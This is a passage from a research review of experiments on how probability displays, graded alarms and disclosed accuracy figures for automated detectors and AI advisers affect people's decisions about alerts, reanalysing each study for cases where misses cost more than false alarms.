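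| Aid's cut-off | False alarms / recommendations | Freezes with no recommendation | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 / 56 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 / 45 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 / 30 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 / 15 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the cut-off from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to costs, trust or how far students followed the advice. Showing the probability at the 20% cut-off lowered costs and led students to follow the advice more. These results favour showing probabilities over suppressing alarms, but they are a weak test of whether false alarms matter, because the higher cut-off only reduced the share of recommendations that were false from 64% to 60%. Students may hardly have noticed the change.

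Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested much less reliable forecasts. Over ten rounds, people in the UK stated what they would pay for protection against an extreme season. Everyone saw a probability, plus a warning if it was 60% or more. In one group, the warnings gave an average probability of about 70%, but the extreme season followed only about 43% of the time. That group paid less for protection after a warning, which was sensible because the warnings overstated the risk so much. Frequent missed alarms made people pay more, with or without a warning. Both effects were small compared with that of the stated probability. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also cite Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) as evidence that less accurate forecasts lower trust and compliance. Their own experiment cannot show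 whether displaying probabilities helped, because everyone saw them.

### A rare and expensive event

LeClerc's last road experiment is closer to an analyst's problem. On one of 60 nights, the temperature might plunge to 0°F or below. Special salt to protect against this cost $2,000, and a plunge without it cost $12,000. Some students saw only the expected low, some also saw probabilities, and some saw how much greater the odds of a plunge were than on a typical winter night. The chance of a plunge differed between groups of about 24 students. The table shows how many bought special salt.

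| Chance of 0°F or below | Temperature only | With probability | With relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

LeClerc puts the threshold for special salt at 17%. But with an expected low of 6°F or less, the roads needed at least regular salt, which cost $1,000, so the extra protection cost only another $1,000. It was worth buying at any chance above 8.3%, which includes all four rows. By that threshold, 81% of students who saw a probability made the wrong choice, compared with 45% of those who saw only a temperature.

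Each student made this choice only once, so the result needs repeating. The small percentage also appeared beside a near-certain chance of an ordinary freeze, which may have made it look negligible. Still, the gap is large and in the same direction as the results just above the threshold in the first experiment.

Relative odds prompted more action, but they can't replace a probability. On ordinary nights, students who saw relative odds did no better than students who saw only a temperature. An alert that is "six times more likely than usual" to be an attack may still have well under a 1% chance of being one.

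### Catching a bus

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) compared nine uncertainty displays with a bus app that shows a single arrival time. The analysis covers 408 people recruited online, who each made up to 40 decisions about when to reach the stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for each minute watching television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. They received a cash bonus based on their coins.

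Reaching the stop a minute too early cost 22 coins. Missing the bus meant waiting for a later one, which cost 14 coins for each minute at the stop and another 14 for each minute of brunch missed. The two errors had different costs, but the ratio between them varied because each cost depended on the length of the wait.

The most successful display was the quantile dotplot. It shows the possible arrival times as a fixed number of equally likely outcomes, each drawn as a dot above its time, with nearby dots stacked. With 50 dots, each stands for a 2% chance. A rider who plans to reach the stop in eight minutes counts the dots to the left of eight. Three dots mean a 6% chance that the bus will already have left. Counting a few dots is easier than judging the area under a curve.

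By the last decision, people who saw a 50-dot display chose times worth 97% of the best possible expected earnings, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw a single arrival time. Their choices were also more consistent. People did nearly as well with 20 dots or with a cumulative curve, whose height shows the chance of still catching the bus at each moment. They did less well with ordinary probability curves and interval bars.

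Text stating the time after which the bus had a 99% or 60% chance of arriving worked almost as well as 20 dots, but text using 85% was little better than showing no uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues point out that a single percentage cannot suit every set of penalties, while dots let riders look up the chance that matters to them.

A gain of 5 points is hard to judge without knowing how well people could do if they ignored the display. Wu and colleagues note that studies of displays usually compare people only with the best possible score. If someone who ignored the display could already score 90% of the maximum, 5 points would be half of the possible improvement.

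### From roads and buses to alert queues

A dotplot helps when a quantity is uncertain, such as an arrival time or the size of a possible fraud loss. Whether an alert is a real attack is a yes-or-no question, so the dots could only show "30%" as "30 in 100". LeClerc found no significant difference between those two formats.

The rarity of real alerts is a bigger obstacle. On the road experiment's more accurate nights, the average chance of a freeze was about 25%, well above the threshold, so acting by default was nearly the best policy. In a queue where one alert in a hundred is real and a miss is penalized ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the best default is to close everything. A probability display then reduces losses only if analysts escalate the few alerts that score above 9.1%, including many that are probably harmless. Students shown probabilities tended to hold back in such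 cases.

Students and bus riders also learned the outcome after every choice, and riders using the best displays improved by about 5 percentage points over the experiment. An analyst who closes an alert about a real attack may not find out for months, if ever. But analysts have evidence beyond the score, such as logs and the account's history, which could help them catch a bad score. People in the road and bus experiments had nothing comparable to check.

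The students also knew the penalty for each error, which analysts usually don't, yet almost none described using the penalties to set a threshold.

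## Is a graded alarm better than a yes-or-no alarm?

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, gives a coarser version of the probability that students saw in the road experiments. In most experiments, people made fewer errors with a graded alarm than with a yes-or-no (binary) alarm that went off easily. But most of these experiments penalized misses and false alarms equally, and the errors people avoided were mainly false alarms.

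### From one score to several levels

Both kinds of alarm use a single score, such as how far a measurement lies above normal. A binary alarm has one cut-off, which can be low (few misses, many false alarms) or high (the reverse). A likelihood alarm usually keeps the low cut-off and adds one or more above it. The added cut-offs sort the same alerts into groups with different positive predictive values, without changing the machine's d′.

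Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin built such alarms for a simulated chemical plant, where 30 of every 100 containers are faulty. The counts below are calculated from the alert numbers and predictive values in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014). The last row shows a binary alarm with its cut-off set where amber begins.

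| Alarm | Alert | Number | Really faulty | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, low cut-off | red | 68 | 29 | 43% |
| Three levels | red | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| | yellow | 52 | 15 | 29% |
| Four levels | red | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| | amber | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| | yellow | 34 | 6 | 18% |
| Binary, high cut-off | red | 34 | 23 | 68% |

An extra level changes the best decision only if it separates alerts above the escalation threshold from alerts below it. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so an operator should act on red and ignore yellow. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 9.1%, and the operator should respond even to the yellow warnings, at 18%. The operator should therefore treat all three colours alike, as with the low binary alarm. The colours could still help an operator who has no time for every alert decide which to handle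 first, but they could also make the operator more likely to ignore yellow.

The cost ratio also determines which binary alarm is better. An operator who obeys the low alarm misses 1 faulty container and repairs 39 good ones, while one who obeys the high alarm misses 7 and repairs 11. If misses and false alarms cost the same, the high alarm has the lower cost-weighted loss, 18 compared with 40. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the low alarm has the lower loss, 49 compared with 81. At that ratio, an operator with the high alarm would do better to repair all 100 containers, for a loss of 70.

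### Three levels under a heavy workload

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced the graded alarm in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Their participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers for signs of a signal, and a coloured light or synthetic voice indicated how likely a signal was. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that the graded alarm improved decisions about the signal when tracking was difficult, but did not affect tracking. The experiment had only four participants.

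Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), tested 60 people. Every eight seconds, the alarm classified a container, and participants decided whether to repair it. At the same time, they ordered chemicals, which required subtraction. Each correct order earned 1.5 points, and each miss or false alarm on a container lost 2. Participants received €10 plus up to €10 more, depending on their points.

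Half of the participants had no information except the alarm. Among them, those with the low binary alarm responded to about 70% of its alerts, while those with the three-level alarm responded to 99% of red alerts and 31% of yellow ones. The three-level group made fewer wrong decisions, completed more orders and trusted their alarm more.

The count of wrong decisions combines misses and false alarms, but the response rates allow an estimate of each. Participants couldn't tell real alerts from false ones of the same colour, so they presumably responded to both equally often. On that assumption, the binary group made about 10 misses and 27 false alarms per 100 containers, and the graded group about 11 misses and 13 false alarms. The graded group's improvement therefore came entirely from fewer false alarms. If each miss counted as much as 10 false alarms, the two groups would have lost about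 the same, 124 for the binary group and 128 for the graded group, compared with 49 for someone who responded to every alert.

### Adding a fourth level

Wiczorek and colleagues repeated the task with 44 students, who used the low binary alarm, three levels or four levels. The points were the same, and the bonus went up to €8. After a practice block with feedback, the experimenters told participants how often each kind of alert was right. The table gives their average responses and the errors these imply, estimated in the same way. (The losses use unrounded errors.)

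| Alarm | Responses | Misses | False alarms | Loss at 1:1 | Loss at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, low cut-off | 38 of 68 | 14 | 22 | 36 | 160 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 13 | 11 | 23 | 136 |
| Four levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 10 | 9 | 19 | 107 |
| Any of the three, with a response to every alert | 68 of 68 | 1 | 39 | 40 | 49 |

Participants made significantly fewer wrong decisions with four levels than with three, and fewer with three than with the binary alarm. Both graded alarms significantly reduced false alarms, but neither significantly reduced misses. The estimates suggest that four levels might prevent a few misses, but an effect that small could easily go undetected in groups of about 15 people. Even so, with misses weighted 10:1 against false alarms, the four-level group would have lost more than twice as much as someone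 who responded to everything, because it ignored almost every yellow warning.

Using more than four levels seems to add little. In *The more the better?* (2015), Balaud and Manzey gave 48 participants alarms with three, four or five levels. Participants made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but the difference between four and five was not significant. Balaud and Manzey conclude that four levels are best. But percentage correct gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so this result does not show how many levels are best when misses cost more.

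### A high binary alarm against four levels

Participants with four levels had mostly acted on red and amber and ignored yellow, as if they had a binary alarm with a high cut-off. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested whether an actual binary alarm with a high cut-off would work as well. They randomly assigned 60 students to a binary alarm with a low cut-off, a binary alarm with a high cut-off, a three-level alarm or a four-level alarm. The points were the same as before, and students could earn a bonus of up to €8.

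The high binary alarm did best. Everyone who had it responded to every alarm and to nothing else. Participants missed significantly fewer faulty containers with it than with any other alarm, even though the alarm alone missed more of them. They also told faulty containers from good ones most accurately, as measured by d′ for the person and alarm together. The four-level alarm produced a higher combined d′ than the low binary alarm, but did not significantly reduce misses. Differences in false alarms fell just short of significance.

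Of the 14 participants analysed in the four-level group, ten ignored at least 90% of yellow warnings, and about half responded to nearly all amber ones. Many therefore reduced the four levels to two. They in effect took the lowest level as permission to do nothing, although it covered a fifth of all the faulty containers.

Because misses and false alarms carried equal penalties, participants could earn more points by ignoring the low alarm than by obeying it. Only 43% of its alerts were real, so a participant who ignored them all would have made 30 errors, against 40 for one who obeyed them all. The high cut-off was also close to the best possible one for equal penalties, while the low cut-off was close to the best for when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The experiment shows that people readily obey an alarm that is right about two times in three, but not that a high cut-off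 is safer when misses are that much worse.

At that ratio, the low alarm would still do better than a fully obeyed high alarm if people responded to at least 88% of its alerts. Participants in the two earlier experiments responded to 56% and 70%. They would presumably respond more often if misses cost more, but people generally adjust too little to unequal payoffs, so 88% may be hard to reach.

Zirk and colleagues doubt that designers will build alarms that miss more threats, because designers could be held responsible for the misses. They recommend an alarm with four levels as a compromise.

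### When a miss costs more points

In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005), misses counted more than false alarms. Thirty students performed simulated flying tasks for half an hour with each of two engine alarms, one binary and one graded. Each session had 100 alerts, of which 18 were real. The binary alarm's alerts all looked and sounded the same. The graded alarm labelled 16 alerts "danger", 14 of them real, and the other 84 "warning", 4 of them real. The experimenters told students how reliable each kind of alert was.

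Students could ignore an alert or check the engine readings and then decide whether to reset the system. They lost 3 points for ignoring a real alert and 1 for checking a false one, and earned points for correct decisions at both stages. If the points from both stages are added together, ignoring a real problem left a student 6 points worse off than handling it correctly, and a needless check left the student 1 point worse off. With that 6:1 ratio, an alert was worth checking if it had more than about a 14% chance of being real. By this standard, binary alerts (18% real) were barely worth checking, "danger" alerts (88%) clearly were, and "warning" alerts (5%) were not.

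| | Binary alarm | Graded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts that students checked | 56% | 80% |
| False alerts that students checked | 54% | 27% |
| Real alerts ignored, out of 18 | about 8 | about 4 |
| False alerts checked, out of 82 | about 44 | about 22 |

Here the graded alarm halved both kinds of error, and its advantage for real alerts was larger when the flying tasks were harder. With misses weighted 10:1 against false alarms, the loss would have been about 123 with the yes-or-no alarm and 58 with the graded one. Checking every alert from the yes-or-no alarm would still have meant a loss of 82.

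The results probably differ from those in Berlin because the "warning" level contained only 4 of 18 real problems, while the yellow level of the Berlin three-level alarm contained 15 of 29. Ignoring the lower level did much less harm in the flying task, but it would be the wrong choice if a miss were more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. At 100:1, the students' responses to the graded alarm would have lost about 380, compared with 82 for checking everything.

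Two features of the experiment make the result less certain. "Danger" alerts were also red and had a higher-pitched tone, so they may have drawn attention partly because they seemed urgent, although Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier research suggesting that reliability matters more than urgency. Also, the only money at stake was a $10 prize for the best performer.

A graded alarm helps little when people would respond to every alert anyway. *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) tested 40 students on a similar flying task, with a malfunction probability of 10% or 90%. At 10%, students' accuracy in telling real alerts from false ones was 0.51 with a yes-or-no alarm and 0.77 with a graded one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At 90%, students responded to almost every alert from either alarm, and their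 accuracy was 0.50 with both.

### When people can check first

The other half of Wiczorek and Manzey's participants could also open a picture of each container that showed for certain whether it was faulty. With the binary alarm, they checked 92% of alerts before acting. With the three-level alarm, they also checked 92% of yellow alerts, but only 37% of red ones, and repaired most of the rest directly.

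Both groups made far fewer errors than participants who couldn't check, and the graded alarm no longer improved accuracy more than the yes-or-no alarm. It did save time, so participants who had it completed more orders. This result is more promising for situations where misses do more harm than false alarms, since participants who could check investigated most of the yellow warnings that those who couldn't had ignored.

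But the picture was quick to open and easy to read. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) made checking more demanding in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, and the graded alarm then had no benefit over the binary one. Changing the proportions of the different alerts didn't affect performance either. An investigation that takes an analyst half an hour is closer to this more demanding condition.

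Wickens and Colcombe also found no general benefit from a graded alarm when people could look at the underlying data. In two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, participants did a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. Adding a middle "maybe" level to the alert did not improve detection of these aircraft overall. Tracking was about 7% worse with the added level in the first experiment, and detection was less accurate with it in the second when tracking was difficult. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether this was a true likelihood alarm, because its levels corresponded to predicted distances between aircraft. In four dissertation experiments, Colcombe found that a lower alert cut-off harmed pilots' performance on their other tasks, and that graded alerts did not offset this harm.

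The pilots' results also qualify the case for high cut-offs. The binary alarm in the first experiment missed 10 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms. The second experiment's alarm had a lower cut-off, and it missed 4 conflicts and raised 16 false alarms. Pilots' own d′ was much higher in the second experiment (3.38 against 1.89, averaged over both kinds of alert), but Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the difference. Because about half the aircraft were real conflicts, 72% of alarms were still correct with the lower cut-off, so the alarm became only slightly less believable. The drop would probably be larger where threats are rare.

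### Graded alarms for metro baggage

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared alarms from a machine that screened X-ray images of passengers' bags, 30% of which contained a forbidden item such as a knife or gun. The machine was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of images. Participants judged 100 images with a binary alarm ("danger" or "safe"), 100 with a graded alarm that added "warning" and "possible safe", and 100 with a system that hid the images it judged safe. Zhou left the last system out of the performance comparison. Participants received a flat 30 yuan, with no penalty for misses or false alarms.

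Which alarm worked better depended on the machine's reliability. At 90% reliability, participants using the yes-or-no alarm had a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.8, compared with 2.56 for the machine alone and 1.87 for participants using the graded alarm. At 70% and 80%, the two alarms did not differ significantly. Zhou suggests that the graded alarm's extra messages add confusion when the machine is nearly always right.

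The analysis covers 18 graduate students, six at each level of reliability, so one or two confused people could have caused much of the drop at 90%. Zhou recruited 21 students but explains the exclusion of only one, who was less accurate than the machine. Removing such people can make joint performance look better than it is. The results justify a larger test of whether graded messages hurt when a machine is very reliable. Zhou's advice to use graded alarms with less reliable machines has weak support, because it relies on interviews and on differences in trust ratings that were not significant.

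Zhou also reports d′ but not separate rates of misses and false alarms, so the results do not show which alarm led people to overlook fewer weapons. The graded alarm could in principle have reduced misses, because it graded the "safe" messages as well as the alarms. At 90% reliability, 3 of the 66 bags that the binary alarm called "safe" contained a forbidden item. The graded alarm marked nine bags "possible safe", including 2 of those 3. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, someone going by the messages alone should open all nine, since 22% contain a forbidden item. Compared with obeying the binary alarm, this would cut misses from 3 to 1 and raise false alarms from 7 to 14, reducing the loss from 37 to 24.

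## Which facts about a system's accuracy help people use it?

A graded alarm gives information about each alert. Interfaces and training materials also describe the machine as a whole, for example by stating that it is "95% accurate", that it detects 87% of threats, or that it has been tested extensively. Experiments comparing such descriptions suggest that people use a machine best when they know how often each type of output is right. But most of these experiments counted a miss as no worse than a false alarm, so they provide little evidence about which facts help prevent misses.

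### Three descriptions of the same detector

Earlier experiments on disclosing a machine's reliability had produced conflicting results, and Du and colleagues suspected the reason was that the experiments had disclosed different figures. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) helped people by telling them how much to trust a device that distinguishes friend from foe, but telling people a monitoring system's hit rate apparently did not help in Bagheri and Jamieson (2004).

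Du and colleagues compared the figures directly in an experiment where students controlled a simulated swarm of drones. They analysed the results of 60 students. In each ten-second trial, the student used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a crosshair. A second screen showed four photos from the drones, and one might contain a person, who counted as a threat. Students could see only one screen at a time. When an automated detector detected a threat, it showed a red alert and played the word "Danger". Otherwise it did nothing.

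Each student worked through 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. In both cases, 15 of the 50 trials contained a threat.

| | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms (real / false) | 13 / 11 | 14 / 4 |
| No alarm (harmless / threat) | 24 / 2 | 31 / 1 |
| Overall success rate | 74% | 90% |
| Positive / negative predictive value | 54% / 92% | 78% / 97% |
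| Hit rate / correct rejection rate | 87% / 69% | 93% / 89% |

One group of students learned the system's overall success rate, another its two predictive values, and a third its hit and correct rejection rates. The students practised calculating their group's figures from an example until they got them right, and the figures stayed on screen during the task.

In the study, compliance means reporting a threat after an alarm without looking at the photos, and reliance means not looking at the photos or reporting a threat when there was no alarm. Each cell below gives the result for the less reliable detector first, then the more reliable one.

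| Students learned | Compliance | Reliance | Correct detection decisions | Total score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 32% / 58% | 47% / 80% | 84% / 90% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 18% / 48% | 84% / 91% | 86% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 33% / 55% | 38% / 60% | 85% / 90% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

Students who knew the predictive values relied on the detector significantly more than either other group. Students who knew the hit and correct rejection rates had the lowest total scores, because they kept leaving the joystick task to look at photos. The groups did not differ significantly in compliance, detection accuracy or trust.

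### What the scoring rewarded

Students scored nothing for a miss or a false alarm. They earned 5 points for correctly passing a harmless trial, and 5 points minus half a point per second for reporting a real threat. They therefore gave up slightly fewer points with a miss than with a false alarm. For example, a student who would have reported a threat in two seconds gave up 4 points by missing it, compared with 5 for a false alarm.

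The predictive values mainly stopped students from checking trials without an alarm, which was the right choice under the scoring rules. In a pilot test, doing both tasks instead of only the joystick task lowered the joystick score by an average of 3.7 points a trial. With the less reliable detector, a trial without an alarm had an 8% chance of containing a threat, so checking it would have gained only about 0.3 points. If the penalty for a miss had been 50 points, ten times the penalty for a false alarm, checking would have gained about 3.8 points, roughly offsetting the joystick loss.

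All trials without an alarm looked the same to students, so the best policy was to check either all of them or none. Du and colleagues instead reason that students should check only as many trials as contain a threat, and so describe reliance rates of 84% and 91% as close to the ideal rates of 92% and 97%.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the errors students made without looking. With the less reliable detector, the group that knew the predictive values would have missed about 1.7 of the 15 threats and raised 2.0 false alarms. The group that knew the hit and correct rejection rates would have missed 0.8 and raised 3.6. If both errors count equally, the first group did slightly better, with a total of 3.7 against 4.4. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, it did worse, with 19 against 11. These estimates leave out mistakes students made when they did look. They suggest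 that knowing the predictive values saved students time, but not that it would reduce the weighted error total where misses matter much more than false alarms.

### Why a hit rate is hard to use

As with the airport scanner, people need Bayes' rule and the base rate to work out from a hit rate how likely an alarm is to be real (its positive predictive value). Du and colleagues point out that people may not know the base rate, ignore it, or mistake the hit rate for the positive predictive value. They did not tell the students in their study that 30% of trials contained a threat.

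Even experts can confuse a test's detection rate with the chance that a positive result is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of positive results are correct, but earlier research found that physicians sometimes put that figure at 80%.

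The same confusion could explain part of the drone result. A student who mistook the less reliable detector's correct rejection rate of 69% for its negative predictive value, which was 92%, would have had good reason to check trials without an alarm. But this confusion can't explain the whole result, because with the more reliable detector, a correct rejection rate of 89% led to 60% reliance, while a nearly identical overall success rate of 90% led to 80%. Students may have found one overall figure easier to act on than two conditional ones.

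Botzer and colleagues found that predictive values best helped people choose an alarm's cut-off, even when they also knew the base rate. The researchers told all participants how common faulty products were and what the payoffs were. Participants then set the cut-off of an alarm that helped them sort faulty products from intact ones.

### Telling people which way a machine errs

Navies generally set mine-detection software to miss few mines, even though this causes many false alarms. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested whether telling users about this helps. Seventy people from a Canadian university looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained one. The software drew a box around anything it classified as a mine.

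Everyone used the software at two settings, for 100 images each. Its d′ was 2.00 and it classified 83% of images correctly at both, but its errors differed. (The predictive values below are calculated from the error counts.)

| Setting | False alarms | Misses | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 of 50 (12%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 87% | 80% |
| Lenient | 12 of 50 (24%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 79% | 88% |

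Before each set of images, half of the participants learned the false alarm rate and that the setting also affected how many mines the software would detect. Misses carried no extra penalty. The researchers promised a bonus of 10 Canadian dollars to the best-performing quarter of participants, but in the end paid it to everyone.

Informed participants trusted the software more. Their criterion stayed about the same, at 1.12 with the strict setting and 1.09 with the lenient one. For uninformed participants, the criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01, meaning they were more willing to report a mine when the software used the lenient setting. The information had no significant effect on participants' own d′ or on their confidence in their ability.

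Knocton and colleagues consider the uninformed participants' shift undesirable because mines were equally common at both settings. That makes sense if the two errors are equally bad. But if missing a mine is ten times as bad as a false alarm, people should be much more willing to report mines at either setting, and the information prevented a small shift in that direction.

Participants also seem to have been very reluctant to report mines. By the paper's formula, their criteria of 1.0 to 1.1 and accuracy of about 82% imply that they missed more than a third of the mines and raised almost no false alarms, though this is a rough estimate from group averages. The lenient software alone missed only a tenth.

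The wording of the information may have limited its value. Participants heard that the software would raise a false alarm on 24% or 12% of trials, but those rates applied only to images without mines. Across all images, the rates were 12% and 6%. Participants heard no figure for misses. The script printed in the paper also appears to describe the setting with more false alarms as detecting fewer mines, when it actually detects more, though this could be a misprint.

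### Describing a machine as well tested

Users often hear only that a system has passed its tests. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the effect of such a description by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or "still undergoing testing".

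The better description made people about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice, and had almost the same effect when the advice came from a human analyst. It had a stronger effect on people who already trusted AI more than average. But the researchers had decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The experiment therefore shows that a reassuring description can make people slightly more willing to follow advice, but doesn't show that it helps them decide when to follow it.

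Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. Cadets switched their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The public hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups, so the size of these figures is uncertain.)

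On the easier images, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials with an AI adviser, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference. But the two groups also differed in nationality and took part three years apart, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to training.

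The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure probably overstates their distrust. The paper's trial counts roughly match the total number of easier trials with an AI adviser, so the 45% seems to include many trials where the correct advice agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

Neither experiment penalized errors or distinguished between mistaking an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, which lets an attacker through, and the opposite mistake, which can kill allies. The adviser always gave advice, so, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, their design could not test whether people fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm, a failure that leads analysts to miss threats the machine has also missed.

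### Accuracy on similar past cases

An overall accuracy figure hides that a machine may do well on some kinds of cases and badly on others. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to show people how often an AI has been right on cases like the current one. Their 272 online participants judged from a table of personal details whether someone in California earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more for a performance bonus of up to $4. Guessing too high and guessing too low counted the same.

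The AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a second model on the AI's successes and failures. This model grouped people by characteristics such as age and education, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right within the relevant group. A typical display read "below $80K", with 80% accuracy overall and 82.5% accuracy for similar individuals.

| What participants saw | Average share correct |
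|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer, after learning that it was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI, getting one or two more answers right out of 40. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy made people more likely to follow it, but didn't tell them which of its answers were wrong. Someone who copied all of the AI's answers would have scored 80%.

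Showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases worked about as well as showing its confidence score, partly because the researchers had selected cases on which the two figures agreed. If the AI's confidence was above 80%, so was its accuracy on similar cases. Both figures were above 80%, and therefore misleading, for four of the AI's eight errors. On those four, participants' odds of following the AI were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy figure as with the answer alone, and 2.8 times as high with the confidence score. On the other four errors, where both figures were low, each display cut the odds by about 40% to 45%.

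*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for physicians from a study of 272 people that appears to be this experiment. According to the abstract, showing overall accuracy did not help, but showing accuracy on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was "wrong but confident". The first two claims match the 2025 results, though the abstract does not mention that confidence scores helped just as much. The claim about confident errors is hard to reconcile with those results. When the AI was confident but wrong, people who saw its accuracy on similar cases followed it more often than people who saw only its answer. They followed it somewhat less often than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant.

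Designers can also describe an AI's weak spots in words. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that people working with an AI made better decisions when they knew which groups of cases it tended to get wrong. Some of the gain came from correcting those errors, but more consistently, people followed the AI more often on all other cases. Following the AI more often helps if the list of weaknesses is complete, but if it isn't, analysts may become less watchful where the AI has a weakness that nobody has found.

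Accuracy on similar cases may still be the wrong figure for an analyst if it combines both of the AI's possible answers, as it did in the income experiment. An analyst deciding whether to accept a "harmless" verdict needs to know how often that verdict was right on similar cases. If it was right 82.5% of the time, there is a 17.5% chance of a threat, and the analyst should escalate the case if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Yet 82.5% sounds reassuring, and in the income experiment, figures above 80% made people follow the AI more.

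### The figure for dismissing a case

When a machine has raised no alarm and the analyst has no other evidence, the chance that the case is a threat is 100% minus the negative predictive value. For the machines above, the table shows this chance and the cost ratio beyond which treating every case without an alarm as a threat would cost less on average.

| Machine | Threats among cases without an alarm | Dismissing is the costlier choice above |
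|---|---|---|
| Drone detector, less reliable | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 12:1 |
| Drone detector, more reliable | 1 of 32 (3.1%) | 31:1 |
| Mine detection, strict setting | 11 of 55 (20%) | 4:1 |
| Mine detection, lenient setting | 5 of 43 (12%) | 7.6:1 |
| Mammogram, 1% base rate | 2 of 893 (0.2%) | about 446:1 |

When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, someone with only the mine-detection software to go on should treat every image as if it contained a mine, at either setting. Participants could not have worked this out from the false alarm rate, which rose from 12% to 24% between the two settings while the chance of a mine in an image without a box fell from 20% to 12%. A hit rate can be just as misleading. In an example where mammograms detect 80% of cancers, the chance of cancer after a negative result is about one in 450, not the one in five that people might infer from the hit rate.

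Of these experiments, only those by Du and colleagues and Botzer and colleagues tested predictive values. The drone experiment gave people the negative predictive value, but penalized a miss slightly less than a false alarm. Two other lines of research are closer to an analyst's decision. In one, researchers told phishing analysts how accurate an AI's verdicts were, and in the other, they warned readers of medical scans about missed cancers.

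A negative predictive value also needs the base rate beside it. If one case in a hundred is a threat, a machine that never raises an alarm has a negative predictive value of 99%. "Two threats per thousand cases without an alarm, compared with ten per thousand overall" shows how much lower the risk is when the machine raises no alarm, while "99.8%" alone does not. To calculate the figure for its own cases, an organisation has to find out how many cases without an alarm were threats. In most alert queues, that would mean regularly investigating a random sample of the cases that analysts would otherwise close.

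## Do frequent false alarms make people miss real threats?

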